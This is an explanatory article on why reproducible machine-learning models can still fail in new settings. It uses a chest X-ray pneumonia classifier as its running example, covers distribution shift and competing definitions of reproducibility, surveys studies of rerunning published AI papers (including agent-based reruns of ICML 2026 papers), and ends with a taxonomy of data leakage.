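# Why reproducible machine-learning models fail in new settings, and how to predict it

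## What reproducing, generalising and predicting failure each mean

Machine learning is a way of building software that derives its rules from examples. Hospitals, banks and scientists use the resulting programs, called models, to predict things such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a country will have a civil war. The evidence that a model works is usually a number, such as 90% of test cases correct. In recent years researchers have found that many of these numbers are unreliable, and they call the problem a reproducibility crisis, a phrase taken from psychology and medicine. Sometimes other teams cannot obtain the published number. But even when the original work is perfectly documented, a model can fail in a new setting. A team may rerun the code and get exactly the same number, then find that the model makes far more mistakes in another hospital.

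### From a pile of X-rays to a tested model

Suppose a team at one hospital is building a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The team collects several thousand past X-rays, each labelled by a radiologist, and splits them into three parts. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe what each part is for. The team uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, which in a neural network are the many adjustable numbers that turn an image into an answer. It uses the validation set to monitor training and check whether the network is merely memorising its examples. It uses the held-out test set only after training, and the share of correct answers on that set is the held-out accuracy.

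The pipeline is every step that turns the training images into a finished model, from preparing the data and choosing the type of network to running the training and picking the final version. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) treats it as a function that takes a training set and some randomness and returns one model. The paper counts all tuning as part of the pipeline, as long as it uses only training data. The distinction between pipeline and model matters because a research paper usually makes a claim about a pipeline, for instance that one training method beats another, while a hospital installs a single model.

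Training is random because it starts from random parameters and adjusts them in small steps, using examples in random order. A number called the random seed controls these choices. *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care* (Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi, 2020) points out that if nobody sets the seed, the computer often silently uses the date or time instead. The same code then produces a different model from the same X-rays on every run.

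What comes out of the network is really a number between 0 and 1, and the team picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which the answer is "pneumonia". An output of 0.8 then means "pneumonia" with a confidence score of 0.8, and an output of 0.1 means "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.9. The scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of correct answers: of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. (Some papers on X-ray classifiers use "calibrate" for moving the threshold, which is a different operation.)

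### What a held-out test estimates

Write $X$ for an image, $Y$ for its true label and $P$ for the distribution that the hospital's cases come from, meaning which patients, diseases and machines turn up there and how often. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, most simply 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The error of a model $f$ on $P$, which statisticians call its risk, is the expected loss over cases drawn from $P$:

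$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

With the simple loss this is the share of all the hospital's cases, future ones included, that the model gets wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all the cases. What the team can compute is the average loss on $m$ test cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This average is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$. It may be too high or too low on a particular test set, but its expected value over random test sets equals $R_P(f)$ for any size $m$.

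The smaller the test set, the further the measured error rate is likely to be from the model's true error rate. If a model errs on 10% of cases, a test on 1,000 images will typically give an error rate between 8% and 12%, and a test on 200 images between 6% and 14%. Small datasets are common. Among the most-used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, Eve and colleagues find that more than half hold fewer than 1,000 samples in total.

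More test images from the same hospital solve that problem, but they don't show how the model will perform at the second hospital. Let $Q$ be the second hospital's distribution. $\hat{R}(f)$ uses only cases from $P$, so its expected value is $R_P(f)$ whatever $Q$ is, and $R_Q(f)$ could in principle lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Castro and colleagues write that learning from the first distribution is arguably pointless if the two may differ without restriction. Any prediction about the second hospital from results at the first therefore needs an extra assumption about what has stayed the same.

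The estimate also requires test cases that have not been used before. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that reusing a test set appears to invalidate the statistical guarantee. A team that tries fifty versions of its classifier on the test images and reports the best one has in effect trained on those images. This is one form of leakage, in which a model gets information it would not have in real use.

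### Three ways the data can change

A difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. The standard kinds follow from two ways of splitting up the joint distribution of images and labels:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The second hospital has older patients, more women or another make of scanner, but any given image still goes with the same chance of pneumonia. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) creates such shifts by changing the mix of scanners or the share of female patients in a test set from PadChest, a public collection with 40% of its X-rays from one scanner and 60% from another. A model can fail under covariate shift even though the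 correct rule has not changed, because its training included few images like the ones it now receives. A change of scanner can also alter $P(Y\mid X)$, however. If a blurrier scanner hides faint opacities, a clear-looking image no longer carries the same chance of disease.

In **label shift**, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, pneumonia may become more or less common but look the same. This can make a classifier's flags much less reliable even if its overall accuracy doesn't change. Suppose that at two hospitals a classifier flags 90% of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. At the first hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia, and 90% of the flags are right. At the second, only one patient in ten has it. Out of 1,000 patients, the classifier correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags another 90, so only half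 of the flags are right. Overall accuracy is 90% at both hospitals. But a confidence of 0.9 that was calibrated at the first hospital is much too high for flagged patients at the second, and too low for the rest, nearly 99% of whom are free of pneumonia.

Under label shift, $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) defines it. Roschewitz and colleagues instead hold $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed, but the problem in the example is that the chance of disease given a flag fell from 90% to 50%.

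In **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y\mid X)$, changes. This can happen when diagnostic criteria change or when radiologists at another hospital apply a different threshold, so that the same image would get a different label. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that this is the main obstacle for chest X-ray models. Their most direct evidence comes from images in a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that other groups had relabelled. They measured agreement between the old and new labels with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% when the labels agree completely. For pneumonia it was as low as 10%.

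The images were identical, so neither scanners nor patients can explain the gap. It is harder to tell whether doctors mean different things by "pneumonia" or some of the labels are wrong, since many labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Cohen and colleagues lean towards real disagreement between doctors, partly because two such labelling tools gave nearly the same labels on another collection, though both tools could be making the same mistake. Their other argument seems weaker. Over half of the diagnoses transferred well between collections and the rest transferred erratically, which they would not expect from covariate shift alone. But a worse scanner, which is a form of covariate shift, could easily cause this by blurring small findings while leaving an enlarged heart visible.

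The remedy depends on the kind of shift. A light correction of the scores often repairs label shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it can badly damage calibration when the cause is covariate shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for concept shift other than reconciling the labels or relabelling some of the data. In practice, moving a model between hospitals tends to involve a mix of all three. Abdelsamea and colleagues add a fourth kind, conditional shift, for cases where the disease itself looks different in another population or on another machine.

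### Competing uses of "reproducible"

Computational reproducibility, the narrowest sense of the word, means that an independent group with the original data and code gets the original result. For the X-ray classifier, a second team runs the hospital's code on the hospital's images with the same random seed and gets 90% again. Beam and colleagues warn that a reproducible study is not necessarily correct.

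Replication means testing the claim again with a new implementation, new data or both. Generalisation is a property of the model, namely how well it performs on data it was not trained on, drawn from the same source unless a different one is specified. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) also treat these as separate concerns in *The worst of both worlds*. For example, a second hospital might write its own version of the pipeline, train on its own X-rays and reach 90% on its own test set. The claim about the pipeline would then have replicated, but either hospital's model might still do badly on the other's patients.

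Some researchers use these words differently. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, describe one tradition that swaps the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable" and another that uses them interchangeably. They also cite a survey at a parallel computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart.

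A broader definition puts the weight on the conclusion. For Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, an experiment is reproducible if independent investigators, following the documentation that the original investigators shared, draw the same conclusion from it. The match can come in three degrees:

- **Outcome:** the second team's classifier gives the same answer on every test image.
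- **Analysis:** the answers differ somewhat, but the same analysis of them leads to the same interpretation.
- **Interpretation:** even the analysis differs, say because the second team uses another measure of accuracy, and the conclusion still stands.

Gundersen also sorts reproductions by whether the second team worked from the text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. Sharing everything makes a reproduction easier, but the reproduction then supports the conclusion only for that code on that data. A team that rebuilds the experiment from the text and reaches the same conclusion has shown that it depends on neither the original code nor the original data. Gundersen writes that having someone else rerun the same experiment on the same hardware has little if any value. That is perhaps too harsh, because other teams often cannot get published code to run at all.

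Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) add correctness to the definition in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They call a finding reproducible if its code and data are available and the data are correctly analysed. Even if anyone can rerun a paper's code and get identical results, the paper fails this standard if its test set overlaps with its training set. They treat poor generalisation as a related but distinct limitation. Whether a narrow test is a limitation or an error depends on what the paper claims. Testing a model on one hospital's X-rays is sound support for the claim that it detects pneumonia at that hospital, but it is a mistake in the analysis if the paper claims that the model detects pneumonia in general.

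*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 self-described reproducibility papers published since 2017 and sorted them into eight topics by main concern.

| Topic | Main question | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Can the original authors get their results again with their own code and data? | 12.9% |
| Reproducibility | Can a different team do so with that code and data? | 16.8% |
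| Replicability | Can a different team get matching results with different code or data? | 15.8% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code give similar results on new data? | 4.0% |
| Model selection | How can one reliably tell which of several models is better? | 19.8% |
| Label and data quality | Are the labels consistent over time and mostly free of errors? | 4.0% |
| Meta and incentives | What encourages or discourages rigorous work? | 13.9% |
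| Maintainability | Does the system still work as people, code and data change? | 12.9% |

Adaptability is the topic closest to the second hospital's problem, and only four of the 101 papers Raff and colleagues counted are about it. They call this neglect one of the most glaring shortfalls in the field. They counted only papers that present themselves as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, so the count leaves out a great deal of research on distribution shift that never uses those words. It does show that the reproducibility literature contains very little about models in new settings.

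### A procedure that always returns the same model

Reproducibility can also be a mathematical property of a training procedure, something one proves instead of checking afterwards. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call a procedure $A$ $\rho$-reproducible if

$$\Pr_{s_1,s_2,r}\big[A(s_1;r)=A(s_2;r)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\rho$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two samples drawn independently from the same distribution $D$, $r$ is a string of random bits that both runs share, and $\rho$ is a small number. In the X-ray example, two teams each gather a fresh set of images from the same stream of patients, agree on a seed and run the same pipeline. With probability at least $1-\rho$, they must get identical models. This is much stricter than requiring a rerun to give the same model, because a rerun keeps the data fixed as well as the seed.

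It seems almost too much to ask, since slightly different data normally give slightly different results. The basic trick is to round. Say the two teams want only to estimate the share of X-rays that show pneumonia, and they get 0.312 and 0.318. They use the shared random bits to lay down a grid with lines 0.1 apart, and each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its estimate. The reports differ only if a grid line happens to fall between the two estimates, and the chance of that is 6%. Agreement has a price in data. For estimates of this kind the necessary number of samples grows with $1/\rho^2$, so cutting the chance of disagreement from 10% to 1% takes about a hundred times as many X-rays. (Even this work ran into the muddle over words. A footnote concedes that the title conflicts with the guidance of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for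 computing, and that the later papers say "replicability".)

A procedure could ignore its training images and always return the same model, which labels every image "no pneumonia". Two runs would agree with probability 1, so the procedure would meet the definition with $\rho = 0$. At a hospital where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the model would be right 90% of the time but miss every case.

This is consistent with the proof by Impagliazzo and colleagues that reproducibility implies generalisation, because generalisation in their theorem means only that a model's error on its training sample is close to its error on $D$. The constant model meets this condition, with an error of about 10% on both. Impagliazzo and colleagues require low error separately in their results on learning classifiers.

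Even when a procedure learns something useful, its reproducibility doesn't establish how well it works outside $D$, because both samples in the definition come from $D$. If two teams obtain the same model $f$ from the first hospital's patients, we can't infer $R_Q(f)$ at the second hospital from their agreement. Both teams' copies of the model will fail on the same images there.

### How often, and on which inputs

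Failure prediction means saying in advance where a model will go wrong, and it takes two forms. A hospital deciding whether to install the classifier wants to know how often it will fail on the hospital's own patients, $R_Q(f)$. The hospital could test this in the ordinary way if it had enough labelled X-rays from those patients. But the images a model receives in use come without true labels, as Castro and colleagues stress, and performance is then difficult or impossible to measure directly. A radiologist with forty X-rays on the screen instead needs to know which of them the classifier has got wrong.

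Confidence scores can help predict how many mistakes a model will make without helping to identify them, and the reverse is also possible. If the scores are calibrated on $Q$, the average confidence equals the accuracy on $Q$, so forty predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 should contain about four mistakes. The radiologist would naturally look for them among the lowest scores. But a classifier that gives every prediction a score of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and gives the radiologist no help in finding the four. Another classifier might give 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its scores separate the mistakes from the correct answers perfectly, but someone estimating accuracy from the average score would expect hardly any mistakes.

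Calibration, like accuracy, is relative to a particular distribution. In the label-shift example, the scores became miscalibrated when pneumonia became rarer, even though the classifier and the appearance of the disease had not changed. To find out whether the scores are calibrated for its own patients, the second hospital needs either labels from those patients or good reason to believe that the relevant part of the distribution has not changed.

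## Rerunning the published work

Suppose a hospital wants to use the pneumonia classifier after reading a paper that reports 90% held-out accuracy. Its team should first try to reproduce this result. The team can run the authors' code on the authors' data or write its own pipeline from the paper's description, and each approach reveals faults that the other misses.

### Running the code or rebuilding it

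Running the code shows whether the released files are complete and produce the published number. It also lets the team compare the program with its description and find discrepancies that the text alone would not reveal. In July 2026 the research-review company SAI used AI agents to rerun papers that had earned a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. According to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), one paper promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as many. Another paper printed a table on the reliability of a model used for grading, but the released code contained neither that model nor any script that could have produced the table.

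But a rerun also repeats the authors' mistakes. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that released code may contain errors or may not implement the method in the article.

A team that rebuilds the pipeline doesn't inherit bugs from the original code, but it has to make every choice that the paper leaves out, such as how far to shrink the images or what to do with uncertain labels. If it gets 82% instead of the published 90%, it can't easily tell whether the paper omitted a detail, the original number is wrong, or the team itself made a mistake.

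Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but not the papers themselves or their code or results. They then compared the agents' output with the published tables cell by cell and traced each discrepancy to the step where it arose. People had already confirmed that these 48 papers were reproducible, so a mismatch was more likely to come from the description or the agent than from an error in the original results.

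The result of a rerun also depends on how far back the team starts. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. It found 58.2% fully reproducible from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. The problems arose in data cleaning, exclusions and the construction of variables. For the X-ray classifier, a rerun from the prepared image files would not test any of the decisions about which patients to leave out. Testing those decisions would require starting from the scans and reports in the hospital archive.

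### Why the same code gives different numbers

Even with complete code, the same data and the same random seed, a rerun may give 89.9% instead of 90%. The usual reason is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1.

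Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and may add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. A different type of GPU or a new software version may also split the sum differently. These variations slightly change the total. When a finished model labels an X-ray, the change matters only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. During training, the differences grow because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step left, and after thousands of steps two runs can produce noticeably different models. Most training software has a setting that forces a fixed order, but it slows training somewhat and normally guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software.

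Changing software versions can also alter results much more than rounding does. For example, a new release of an image library may use a different default method to shrink images, so the model receives slightly different X-rays.

Hosted models, which run on a company's servers, add a source of variation that the user cannot see. The server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how the chip divides its sums, which can change the last digits of the results. If two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. This can happen even when the user has switched off random sampling. Companies also withdraw models. Four of the ICML papers that SAI audited depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can rerun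 those experiments.

A hosted model can answer the same question differently each time it is asked. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the same questions about the same 400 papers five times. All five answers agreed for more than 95% of the papers on whether the paper specifies its hardware, but for only 74% on whether it describes the experimental setup. The repeats do not show how much of this variation came from rounding and how much from random sampling, but anyone rerunning a study built on such answers would face both.

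The team should decide how large a difference it will accept before it sees the new result, because afterwards almost any gap can look like noise. The right margin depends on what the team repeats. If it runs the original saved model on the same 1,000 test images, only rounding and software differences can change the result. A one-point drop in accuracy, to 89%, would mean that at least ten images had received a different answer, and rounding could cause that only if their scores were almost exactly at the threshold. The usual margin of about two points for a test of this size doesn't apply here, because it accounts for chance differences between samples of images, and the team is reusing the same sample.

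If the team retrains the model, it should base the margin for a match on the spread of results over several retrainings. If it rebuilds the pipeline, it can only require that the conclusion be the same. When the paper claims that method A beats method B by two points, the team should compare that gap with the gap in the rerun, because a rerun in which B wins could still fall within a margin of three points on each accuracy.

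Gundersen and colleagues grade each repeated experiment as identical, consistent (the same conclusion from different numbers) or failed. This scale is sensible, but it leaves room for judgement after the results are known. In a sample entry from Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for AI agents that rerun papers, an F1 score of 0.841 against a published 0.843 counts as reproduced "within noise", but the entry gives no figure for the noise.

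### How often teams succeed

Published success rates vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to reimplement the algorithms of 255 papers without the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.4%, counting a paper as a success if about three quarters of its claims held up. Raff worked alone over several years and chose papers relevant to his own software library, which favoured statistical methods. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that the rate is too high for the field as a whole, since someone who has implemented many similar methods gets better at the next one. They report that the rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted the original authors.

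Gundersen and colleagues did not contact authors in their own study because they held that the documentation should be enough. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, and allowed 40 hours of work for each of the remaining 22. Seven papers had public code and data, and the team fully reproduced five of them, partially reproduced one and failed to reproduce one. The other 15 had public data only, and these gave one success, four partial successes, five failures and five attempts that produced no result. Counting partial successes, the team reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data only (33%).

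These rates rest on a lenient definition of success. A paper counted as a success if none of the experiments the team completed had failed, however few those were. The team left some experiments incomplete for all seven papers with code. It completed only one of ten experiments for one success and four of eighteen for another. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain with so few papers. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06.

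Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that poor documentation of data is associated with failure to reproduce a result, while poor documentation of code hardly matters as long as the code is shared. The claim about data is plausible, because they failed to reproduce the result in all five cases where the online dataset did not match the one in the paper. The claim about code doesn't follow, because they could find most code faults only in papers that had shared their code, and they reproduced nearly all of those papers anyway. They support their conclusion with a statistical model that uses 20 types of problem to classify the 22 papers as reproduced or not. It classifies 91% correctly, but they tested it on the same papers they used to fit it, and a high score is expected with almost as many features as papers.

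### From seven papers to 56,800

Coakley and colleagues used these two rates to estimate reproducibility across the field. They collected 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the text of each for seven things, including a link to the code, a public dataset and a description of the hardware. About 92% of the papers were empirical. In 2024, 64% of those had both open code and open data, 27% had open data only, and 9% used private data. The estimate for that year is a weighted sum:

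$$0.64\times 0.86+0.27\times 0.33\approx 0.55+0.09=0.64$$

So about 64% of empirical papers from 2024 should be reproducible. The share of papers with both code and data is also 64%, but this is a coincidence. In 2014 the corresponding shares were 11% and 57%, and the same calculation gives 28%. The calculation in effect counts papers with private data as failures, although their true reproducibility rate is unknown. Leaving them out would raise the 2024 figure to 70%.

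The estimate uses the same two rates for every year, so the whole rise from 28% to 64% comes from more sharing. Nobody reran any of the 56,800 papers for this estimate. Of the 64% for 2024, 55 percentage points depend on the seven papers with code and data in the earlier study, all from 2016 or before, so small changes to that group would change the result a lot.

| Rate with code and data | Rate with data only | Estimate for 2024 |
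|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7, as published | 5 of 15 | 64% |
| 5 of 7, if one more paper had failed | 5 of 15 | 55% |
| 49%, the low end of the 95% interval for 6 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 40% |
| 97%, the high end of that interval | 5 of 15 | 71% |
| 5 of 7, without partial successes | 1 of 15 | 48% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which Coakley and colleagues also apply. They account only for sampling error, and other studies suggest that the rate could be far lower. Gundersen and colleagues cite Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), who reproduced only two of eight language-processing papers with open code and data. Replacing the 86% with that rate would lower the 2024 estimate to 25%. However, Arvan, Pina and Parde may have applied a stricter standard, and their eight papers are no better a basis for an estimate than the seven behind the 86%.

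Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain and say that it rests on the best source data they could find. They also note that Gemini counted a paper as having open code if the text mentioned a link, whether or not the link still worked or the code was complete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the code itself for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference. They could retrieve code for 87 papers. In only 8% of cases, the agent found the code that produced every result it traced.

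The estimate does show fairly well that sharing has grown enormously. Conferences have tried to encourage this with reproducibility checklists, forms on which authors state whether they have provided code, data, settings and so on. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has had an optional statement since 2022. Coakley and colleagues fitted trend lines to seven items at each of the five conferences, before and after the checklist or statement was introduced. If these had helped, most of the 35 trends should have become steeper. Only 15 did, fewer than the 17 or 18 one would expect by chance (p = 0.84). Hardware was the clear exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing it rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 afterwards.

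This is weak evidence against checklists. The test looks for a change in slope, so it could miss a one-off jump, and the "after" line for ICML is based on only two years of data. Where most papers already used open data, the share also had little room to grow. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier report on NeurIPS and ICML by Pineau and colleagues (2021), who found that code sharing became more common after checklists were introduced. The larger problem may be that hardly anyone verifies the checklist answers, as Iversen and colleagues point out.

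The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge goes further by inviting people to do the checking. It has run since 2018, and NeurIPS announced it as an official conference track in 2026 (*MLRC 2026*). The organisers accept papers that test specific published claims, whether or not the claims hold up, but a journal must first review and accept each paper, which takes time. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for the year, while the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published more than 12,000 in 2024.

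### Thousands of reruns by AI agents

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, tried to check all the papers accepted to the ICML 2026 conference. For 19 days ending on 2 August 2026, anyone could have a coding agent try to reproduce a paper and publish a log of what it did. Abid (2026) reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and at least one was falsified or contested in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

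One verified claim is a low bar, and only 266 papers (12%) were counted as fully reproduced. SAI's audit of the 168 ICML talks used a stricter measure and had comparable results. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reruns and reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 程 gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Neither set of figures measures the failure rate of ICML papers. Participants in the Hugging Face event could choose which papers to work on, and Abid attributes many of its inconclusive cases to missing materials and to tests at too small a scale.

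An AI model judged the logs. Hugging Face awarded two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully falsifying it, and one for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale. Giving equal points for reproducing and falsifying is a good rule because it removes the temptation to confirm everything, but the scoring also encouraged people to file many logs. The two highest scorers filed 363 and 352, nearly twenty a day each, so neither can have checked many of them closely by hand.

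The judge model, GLM-5.2, graded each log on the evidence inside it, as its instructions required, so it could reach conflicting verdicts on the same claim. Under a post by ProCreations, who came second, a commenter counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one log and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about networks, covering a range of values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the statement failed there. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, and also saw a miss at 0.66 but put it down to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as verified in that log. Someone who wants to know whether the claim is true therefore has to compare the two experiments. The test at the endpoint looks like the better one, since a single failure inside the stated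 range is enough to refute the claim.

The small-scale tests sometimes hardly tested the paper. In one log, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* (2026), a participant measured whether a model solved more problems when given several attempts. The participant treated this as a stand-in for claims about better reasoning, broader coverage or more efficient computation, since most ICML papers on language models make such claims. Whatever the result, it would not have been evidence for or against any particular method. Hugging Face's rules limited such work to one point per claim, but a participant could still earn full marks after replacing a paper's commercial model with an open one of similar class, provided that the replaced model was not the paper's own contribution. A claim that holds with the substitute arguably has stronger support than a plain rerun would give it, though a failure may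 be due to the substitute.

Reviewers also later disproved several of the falsifications, according to Abid, who argues that people still need to oversee the agents, particularly to spot faulty assumptions and interpret behaviour over long runs. Other findings survived review, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a method whose code minimised a different loss from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. Authors have confirmed several findings and started on corrections. The event seems most useful for finding candidates for closer inspection, and the 23% shouldn't be read as the share of ICML papers with a false claim.

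### Two diagnoses of the crisis

Some researchers think the reproducibility crisis is mainly a problem of missing code and documentation. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, argue that released code should be better engineered so that others can verify it. Gundersen and colleagues would make sharing code and data the default and let conferences reject papers whose authors withhold either without good reason. Other researchers think the main problem is that too many conclusions do not follow from the experiments, even when the code runs perfectly.

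The gap between six of seven and five of fifteen supports the missing-materials view, although careful researchers may be more likely both to share their code and to get things right. The 2026 reruns also support that view. Missing files, broken software dependencies and unfinished instructions account for many of the failures in SAI's audit. Iversen and colleagues found two main kinds of discrepancy at NeurIPS: incomplete code, and mismatches between what the paper describes and what the code does. A mismatch fits either view, because it may be sloppy documentation or it may mean that the experiment never tested the method in the paper.

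The clearest case of an unsupported conclusion is a claim about min-p, a method for choosing the next word when a language model writes text. Its inventors asked people to rate the output and claimed that min-p consistently scored higher than a rival method in all settings. Schaeffer (2026) re-examined the ratings and found that the original analysis had left out a third of them, those for a second rival method, without explanation. The inventors had also pooled all settings into one test, which cannot show that a method wins in each, and an exact rerun would have repeated that error. When the twelve comparisons were tested separately, only five favoured min-p. Running twelve tests raises the risk of a false positive, so Schaeffer applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, only one comparison still favoured min-p.

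It is harder to say how common such cases are. 程 describes a study from late 2025 in which a checker built on GPT-5 looked for objective errors in published AI papers and flagged at least one in 99.2% of them. Over half of the errors were in formulas and mathematics, and many were presumably harmless. More importantly, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one error that could affect how a reader interprets the results. When Iversen and colleagues checked the reliability of their own tool, eleven researchers reviewed 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, or 10% counting trivial ones. This suggests that most of the discrepancies it finds are real, but a paper's conclusion may still hold despite a discrepancy. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested,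 including one that won an award at ICML 2022. The list shows that errors get past reviewers even at top conferences, but it doesn't give a rate.

Results from economics hint at what more sharing would and wouldn't achieve. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on 4,452 published packages of code and data from five journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Some of these are surely minor. Every article had a package, so missing materials can't be the whole explanation, but nobody could have found the discrepancies without the packages.

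The two diagnoses therefore conflict less than they seem to. Schaeffer needed the original ratings to show that the conclusion about min-p was wrong. Similarly, the hospital's team needs the original data split to check whether any patient appears in both halves, and a working pipeline to see how much the model changes when it is retrained. If the team cannot reproduce the 90% at all, it doesn't know which model or which images the 90% describes. Anyone who wants to rely on the published number therefore needs a rerun, though a hospital with a finished model and enough labelled X-rays of its own could test the model directly and ignore the paper.

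A successful rerun is not sufficient either, because the test may still be unsound, as in the min-p case, and the conclusion may not hold on new data. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the study behind their two rates did not examine whether conclusions hold on new data.

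## Checking that the test data were kept separate

If the hospital's team reruns the authors' code and gets 90% again, the classifier may still do much worse on new patients, even at the hospital that supplied the data. This can happen if the authors split their X-rays at random, image by image. Many patients have several X-rays taken days apart, so some end up in both the training set and the test set. The network can learn to recognise such a patient by the shape of the ribs or a pacemaker, and then repeat the diagnosis given in training. The faulty split is in the code, so every rerun returns the same 90%. A fixed seed and better documentation make that result easier to reproduce but don't correct the split.

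Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship does not exist in the cases the scientific claim is about, so the measured accuracy is usually too high.

### Eight types of leakage

Their taxonomy has eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
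|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | A team reports accuracy on the images it trained on. |
| | Preprocessing on all the data | A team copies its rare pneumonia images to balance the classes and splits afterwards, so copies of one image land on both sides. |
| | Feature selection on all the data | A team uses every patient, including the test patients, to pick the most predictive genes. |
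| | Duplicates | A team merges two public collections that share some images. |
| Features that would not be available in use | Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs. |
| Test data that do not represent the population of interest | Temporal leakage | A model trained on data from 2020 "predicts" events in 2015. |
| | Dependence between training and test cases | Tissue images from one patient appear on both sides, although the claim is about new patients. |
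| | Sampling bias | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. |

A careful reader of the code can often find where the test data were not kept separate. Illegitimate features are harder to spot because recognising them takes knowledge of the subject. A list of a patient's drugs reveals the answer if the model predicts high blood pressure, but it may be a reasonable input for predicting a stroke.

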